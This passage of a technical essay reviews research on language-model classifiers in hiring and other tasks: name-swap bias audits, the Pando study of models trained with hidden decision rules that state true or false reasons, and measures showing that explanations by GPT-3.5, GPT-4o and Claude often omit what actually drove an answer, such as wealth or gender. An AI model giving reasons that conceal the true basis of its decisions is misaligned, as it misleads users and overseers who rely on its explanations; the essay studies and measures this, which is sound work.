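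The LIBERTy paper answers the wider objection by arguing that the benchmark doesn't need realistic causes, because it compares explanation methods with effects inside the classifier, which are real even though the applicants are invented. This is a good defence of the comparison between methods, but a weaker one of the sensitivities, because the total effects, unlike the direct effect, depend on the assumed numbers. If the weight of gender in the education equation were 0.8 instead of 0.4, a change of gender would change the degree about twice as often. GPT-4o's expected response to gender would then go from 0.27 to 0.54, although GPT-4o itself would be the same.

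### Changing only the name

Researchers who study hiring have long measured something close to the direct effect by sending out pairs of applications that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of profiles with the same education and work history, one with a typically White name and one with a typically Black name, and answered yes or no to a phone interview for each profile. The paper defines the gap as the share of yes answers for White names minus the share for Black names.

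| Model (release) | Pairs with different answers | Yes only for the White name | Yes only for the Black name | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 5.8% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 3.8% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 15.2% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 7.4% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 5.9% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

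Only the oldest model favoured White names. Of the 13 later ones, nine significantly favoured Black names (seven after correcting for the number of models tested), and the rest showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues found a similar reversal for gender, with most of the later models favouring women. Llama 3.1 had the largest race gap, although hardly any of the concepts in the violence interviews seemed to affect its answers.

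GPT-5.4-mini's results show why the individual and average effects both matter. The average effect of changing the name is indistinguishable from zero, but the change still altered the model's answer for one pair in 14, almost equally often in each direction. The model may respond to particular names, favour different groups for different jobs, or give arbitrary answers in close cases. Testing pairs with two White names would help to distinguish these explanations. If the answers within those pairs differed just as often, the changes would have little to do with race.

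This audit doesn't include GPT-4o, but other tests suggest that its low figures for job applications don't hold generally. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that *JobFair*, a benchmark based on real anonymised résumés, showed significant gender bias in GPT-4o in healthcare, finance and construction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the result can also depend on details of the prompt unrelated to the applicant. With a simple prompt that warned against bias, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and several other models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers kept the warning but added a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over White applicants and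 women over men. A classifier's reliance on race can therefore vary with the prompt, and a test with a bare prompt can miss it.

Changing the name doesn't cover every way a text can convey race. Karvonen and Marks removed all names and added membership of a college's alumni network instead, either at a historically Black college such as Howard or at a mostly White one such as Georgetown. This was enough to produce a gap, but colleges also differ in prestige. To find out whether race was involved, the researchers intervened inside the open models. They took a race direction $u$ from a separate set of texts and set the amount along it to $b$, the midpoint between the averages for the two groups:

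$$h' = h + (b - h^\top u)\,u.$$

Setting it to zero instead had left some models unable to give a valid answer. With the midpoint, the gap between the colleges shrank considerably, as did the gaps in the other tests, usually to less than 1%. This is fairly good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had shown that the same edit doesn't change a preference between two equally White colleges of different prestige, since a direction for race could easily also contain information about prestige.

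## Planted rules and the reasons models give

Researchers know that a model uses a concept when they have planted it themselves, as with the actor names in GPT-2's film reviews, but they can't look up whether a hiring model uses race. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted rules on a larger scale. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make decisions using hidden rules, and measured how much different tools help someone work out a rule. Some copies also give true or false reasons for their decisions, so the experiment compares looking inside a model with asking it.

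### Ten facts about a car

In the car-purchase scenario, each input is a short text stating ten facts about a car. Five of them each have two possible values: the brand (Toyota or BMW), colour, drivetrain, interior and condition (new or used). The other five are numbers, such as the year, horsepower and price. The model answers yes or no when asked whether to buy the car.

The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the ten facts. A one-fact rule might be "yes if the car is used". A two-fact rule might check the drivetrain and then compare the horsepower with a threshold that can depend on the drivetrain. Zhong and colleagues drew a new random tree for each model. They also built scenarios about choosing films and judging whether a request violates a policy.

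Each model learned its rule from 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different wordings. The researchers kept only models that followed the rule more than 95% of the time in a wording not used in training. A third of the models learned to give only the answer, a third to add the true reason, and the rest to add a false reason taken from a second tree that shared no facts with the first. For example, a model in the last group that decides by the car's condition might answer "yes, because the brand is BMW".

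The test measures how well an agent can predict a model's decisions. GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs with the model's answers and, in most versions, the output of one tool on the same inputs. It writes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new inputs. The agent can't choose or change the ten inputs.

Six of the tools look inside the model. *Gradient attribution* asks how much a tiny change in each token's input vector $e_t$ would change the logit difference $\Delta$ between yes and no:

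$$s_t = \left\|\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t}\right\|.$$

A fact's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. *Relevance patching* (RelP) works similarly but uses modified rules to pass the signal back through the layers. The *logit lens* applies the model's output step to the activations at each layer to show which words the model would favour if it stopped there. A related tool lists the tokens whose input vectors most resemble the activation. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) tool lists the features that most affect the answer and describes what each responds to. *Circuit tracing* graphs how features influence one another, from the input to the answer.

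To get the model's own explanation, the researchers write "yes, because" or "no, because" after the input and let the model continue.

### Asking compared with looking inside

The table gives the agent's accuracy on the new inputs, averaged over all scenarios and rules. Always guessing the more common of the ten answers gives about 48%.

| Information besides the ten answers | Model gives no reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
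|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Similar tokens | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model gives true reasons, asking for them works at least as well as using any of the tools. When it gives no reasons or false ones, the two gradient methods add roughly 3 to 5 points, and the other tools don't reliably help. False reasons lowered the agent's score by only 1.9 points. GPT-5.1 can check a stated rule against the ten answers, and it presumably rejected many of the false rules.

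Each figure has a 90% margin of about ±2 points, so some of the intervals overlap. The differences between tools are probably more certain than the margins suggest, because much of each margin comes from some rules being harder than others, and every tool was tested on the same models and the same ten answers.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve accuracy. An agent that makes the best possible use of its information gains at most $\sqrt{I/2}$ in accuracy, where $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answers, beyond what the ten examples and the explanation already provide. If the explanation already states the rule, $I$ is zero and the tool cannot improve accuracy.

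GPT-5.1 doesn't make perfect use of the examples, which complicates the comparison. The researchers wrote a simple program that draws 200,000 random trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote. It uses no information from inside the model, yet it reached 77.1% for models without reasons and 78.5% for models with false reasons, about the same as gradient attribution. The program has the advantage of knowing that the rule is a tree. Even so, a tool could raise GPT-5.1's accuracy by that much just by making up for this weakness.

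Gradients do help the agent identify which facts matter. For models without reasons, the agent's F1 score for naming these facts was 61.6% with the ten answers alone, 73.6% with gradient attribution and 78.4% with RelP, while the tree program scored 68.0%. Much of this advantage disappears when the agent makes predictions, because it must also know the thresholds and how the facts combine. A four-fact tree has 16 endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. For four-fact rules, accuracy was between 57% and 61% with every tool. RelP helped most with two-fact rules, raising accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4%, and when the agent had three answers instead of ten, adding about ten points.

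### What the other tools pick up

A tool can respond to a fact because the model represents it or because the model's answer depends on it. To separate these two reasons, Zhong and colleagues took each tool's scores for the five two-valued facts in 80 car-purchase models. They measured how much of the variation in the scores came from which fact was scored, which value it had, and whether that model's rule used it. The table includes three ways of selecting SAE features.

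| Scores from | Which fact it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, features that most affect the answer | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

RelP's scores depend mostly on whether the rule uses the fact. If one model uses a fact and another doesn't, RelP scores the fact higher in the model that uses it about 90% of the time, averaged over all ten facts. Gradient attribution does so 85% of the time, and the logit lens and SAE scores do no better than chance. With the logit lens, for example, "brand" might always score higher than "condition", regardless of how the model uses them.

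One model in the paper answers yes when the car is used. For a used white BMW, the SAE's car-related features include one for the BMW brand and others for model years and for describing condition. These features are active because the text mentions those things, so the agent can't tell from them which one affects the answer. RelP gives its highest score, 7.85, to condition, but price is close behind at 6.82. In models that don't use the fact in question, the average score is 2.5 for condition and 7.3 for price, so condition scores about three times its average here and price scores slightly below its average. The agent received only the raw scores and could probably have used RelP more effectively if they had been corrected this way.

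The same gap exists between what a probe can detect and what a label depends on. Gradient attribution does better because it estimates the effect of a change, although only of a tiny change.

The analysis is less fair to the other tools than the table suggests. The SAE scores count only features whose descriptions mention the fact, but the features that most affect the answer almost never had such descriptions. Those features may still carry the decision, with descriptions such as "artistic or cultural expressions". The logit-lens score measures how strongly the model favours the fact's name as the next word, but there is little reason to expect a model about to answer "yes" to favour the word "condition". The results show that these outputs don't help an agent that reads them as words, but the activations behind them may still contain the information.

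To establish the correct answers for F1, the researchers used a much simpler method. They changed one fact at a time to random values, 10,000 times each, and counted the fact as relevant if the model's answer changed more than 1% of the time. An auditor who can query a model freely could do something similar with far fewer queries. The tools have an advantage only because the agent is limited to ten fixed examples, and that advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows.

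### How natural is a planted rule?

Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool which fails on these simple rules is unlikely to succeed on harder, real ones. The setting is easy in that the text names every fact, at most four of the ten matter, and the facts vary independently of each other. A review doesn't come with a list of its concepts, and praise, enthusiasm and exclamation marks tend to occur together. Pando doesn't test whether a tool can separate two correlated concepts, which has been the main difficulty in most of the other cases. The gradient methods' success may therefore not carry over to ordinary text.

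The other tools' failure may not carry over either. The training altered only some of the matrices in the attention layers. Features for a car's condition might therefore respond exactly as before, while the rule lies in what the attention heads do with them. A classifier that learns gender from biographies, by contrast, uses features that the language model already had, and Marks and colleagues repaired such classifiers by removing SAE features. (Mixing general text into Pando's training, to keep the model closer to its original state, didn't make the SAE tool any more useful.)

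The training also damaged the models. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the car-purchase models that give no reasons. (A "model organism" is a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour.) These models kept 85.7% of the original Gemma's score for chat quality, but scored 46.7% on how natural their written reasoning looked, where 100% means that a judge can't tell it from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained them on the same rules with a method that compares preferred and rejected answers, and most of the damage disappeared. The logit lens became more useful mainly in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that the logit lens did badly in Pando partly because of the training.

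Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give models with about a billion parameters harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Even among models that showed a quirk equally often, the tools' success at detecting it varied widely with the training method. Working the quirk into the model's original training data, which is more realistic, often made it harder to detect than adding it afterwards. A ranking of tools based on one way of planting rules is therefore weak evidence of how well they would work on naturally learned classifiers, even when it covers 720 models.

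Asking the model was the best method in Pando when the model's reasons were true, and it also matters in a more natural setting. Wang and colleagues planted demographic biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as a tendency to choose a lower dose for Asian patients, by training it only on the answers. They let it reason in its own words. Across 163 such models, an auditor without tools for inspecting the model's internals did better the more often the written reasoning mentioned the bias (rank correlation 0.79). Some biases appeared in the reasoning much more often than others.

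### Do ordinary models give their real reasons?

Models may give false reasons even outside such experiments, when nobody has trained them to. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

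Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure, *causal concept faithfulness*. It has two parts for each concept $C$ in a question $x$. The first is the concept's effect on the answer:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x_{c \to c'}$ is the edited question, $n$ is the number of alternative values, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the distribution of answers moves. In the nurse example, the shares for the two candidates go from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%, so the effect of gender is

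$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42.$$

The second part, EE, is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason, counted across the original question and its edited versions. EE is zero for gender. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question, so it is high if the explanations mostly mention the concepts that matter most.

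GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and wrote the edits, and each model answered every version 50 times. Because a question has only a few concepts, the researchers used a statistical model that pools information across questions. The questions are multiple choice, and their passages are often longer than a sentence. BBQ's questions are about which of two people fits a description when there is too little evidence to tell, and MedQA contains problems from medical licensing exams. The table gives average faithfulness, with 90% intervals.

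| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Each dataset has only 30 questions, so the intervals are too wide to rank the models, though the weakest model comes first on both.

The individual questions are more informative. In one from BBQ, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. One checks the oven temperature, and the other asks for help with the measurements. The question is which of them is incompetent.

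| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned | Claude: effect | Claude: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |

The men's wealth greatly affected GPT-4o's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned what the men were doing, which hardly affected the answer. The plain correlation for these three concepts is −0.50, and pooling with the other questions brings the score to −0.34. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 because its most influential concept is also the one it always mentions. But it leaves out wealth almost as consistently as GPT-4o, and users would most want to know about this omission. None of the three concepts had much effect on Claude's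 answer, so its score of 0.45 means very little. A single correlation is a poor summary of so few concepts, and Matton and colleagues rightly put more weight on *how* the explanations mislead.

The researchers found two kinds of hidden influence in BBQ. One is ordinary social bias. When they swapped the two men's wealth, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent, though its explanations ignored wealth. The bias here was against the rich man, contrary to the usual stereotype. The other influence, which earlier work on this task had not reported, seems to come from safety training. With the original question, all three models almost always answered that it was impossible to tell, and the GPT models' explanations cited ambiguous evidence. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, which made the evidence no less ambiguous, both GPT models often chose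 the man asking for help. The mention of social status had apparently made them less likely to choose either man, but their explanations didn't mention this effect.

In a MedQA question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It almost always mentioned her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of further treatment (0.10), which had smaller effects.

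The measured effects depend on GPT-4o's edits, which sometimes contain errors, and the method can fail when concepts are correlated. The three models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) applies the measure to Qwen3.5 models and counts *hidden* concepts, whose effect is much larger than their share of mentions, and *unsound* concepts, whose effect is much smaller. Its remedy chooses which concepts to remove based on which ones the model names as reasons. This reduced the number of both kinds in Qwen3.5-27B. In the 9B model, the number of hidden concepts didn't fall, because the model named different concepts each time it answered.

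Researchers can also compare an explanation with the model's activations. *NeuroFaith* (2025) measures the importance of each concept an explanation names by erasing that concept's direction inside the model. This can reveal concepts that the explanation cites but the model doesn't use, though it misses gender in the nurse example because the explanation never names it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) starts from SAE features instead and reports that, across five models, the text may not mention features that support both the written reasoning and the direct answer.

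Training might make explanations more honest. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no version of the same comparison. It checks whether an added detail changes the decision and whether the explanation cites that detail. The underlying measure is again a correlation, so a model can't score well just by citing every detail.

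### Asking a model to change its own label

A model can also explain a label by rewriting the text so that the model would label it differently. Researchers can check such a *counterfactual self-explanation* by having the model label the new text. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models this way on several tasks, including the SST-2 film reviews. In one version the model could edit freely, while in the other it first named the parts of the text that had caused its label and then changed only those. The table gives the share of rewrites that received the intended label, and how much of the text the successful ones changed.

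| Model | Free edit: success | Free edit: text changed | Named parts only: success | Named parts only: text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 80% | 24% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 76% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 59% | 73% | 30% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98% | 48% | 83% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 72% | 86% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 92% | 49% | 76% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 42% | 83% | 66% |

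When the models could edit the sentence freely, they usually managed to change the label, but often by replacing most of the sentence. A new sentence with the opposite opinion gives little evidence of which words in the original produced the label. When the models could edit only the parts they had named, six of the seven succeeded less often. Free editing was also less successful on other tasks, with success rates of 23% to 91% for natural language inference and 13% or less for changing the answer to a maths problem.

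These figures come from a fresh conversation. When the earlier label and the request to rewrite remained in the conversation, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 92% to 54% on SST-2 and rose from 72% to 95% on inference. In both cases the model is influenced by something besides the text, so a fresh conversation is the fairer test.

Larger models are better at this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models on longer film reviews and on inference. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) changed its own label 3.0% of the time, and the largest (70 billion) did so 82.4% of the time. For Qwen, the rate rose from 16.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 94.0% at 72 billion. Over both tasks, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

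This may only mean that larger models are better writers, although Kalyvas and colleagues take it as a sign that these models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. Anyone who understands film reviews can rewrite one to reverse its verdict without knowing anything about the classifier. In Wang and Song's test, crowd workers' rewrites changed DeepSeek Flash's label about as often as the larger models' own rewrites changed theirs. To show self-knowledge, a model would have to write edits that change its own labels more often than another model's equally fluent edits do, preferably on texts where the two classifiers disagree.

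Another test limits the edit to a few words. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B for the most important words in a review and blanked them out. The same model then filled the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and classified the result. On SST-2 sentences, replacing one word changed GPT-4o's label 62% of the time, and replacing three changed it 81% of the time. On IMDB reviews, which are much longer, replacing three words changed the label only 44% of the time. But Tan and colleagues compared only different ways of asking for the important words. Adding "hardly" or "sadly dull" almost anywhere in a short sentence could reverse its sentiment, so the 62% should be compared with the rate for words that the model did not name.

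The size of an edit is easiest to judge when the exact boundary between labels is known. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, the age and education of different people and had them predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. They tested every combination of age and education, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each label. When the models could edit freely, 97% of their edits changed the label on average. When they were asked for the smallest edit that would change the label, only 36% of their edits changed it.

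Suppose a model predicts a high income for graduates aged 38 or older, and the person is a 30-year-old graduate. A free edit might change her age to 50 and give her a doctorate, which changes the prediction but doesn't show whether age or education was responsible. A minimal edit might change her age to 33, which doesn't change the prediction. In a similar task with house prices, when o3 made free edits to get a high price, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time.

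When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its unsuccessful edits failed under every wording, so unstable labels don't explain most of these failures. Running the model again on each edit it proposes would catch them with one more query per edit, but finding out whether an edit was larger than necessary requires searching through smaller edits.
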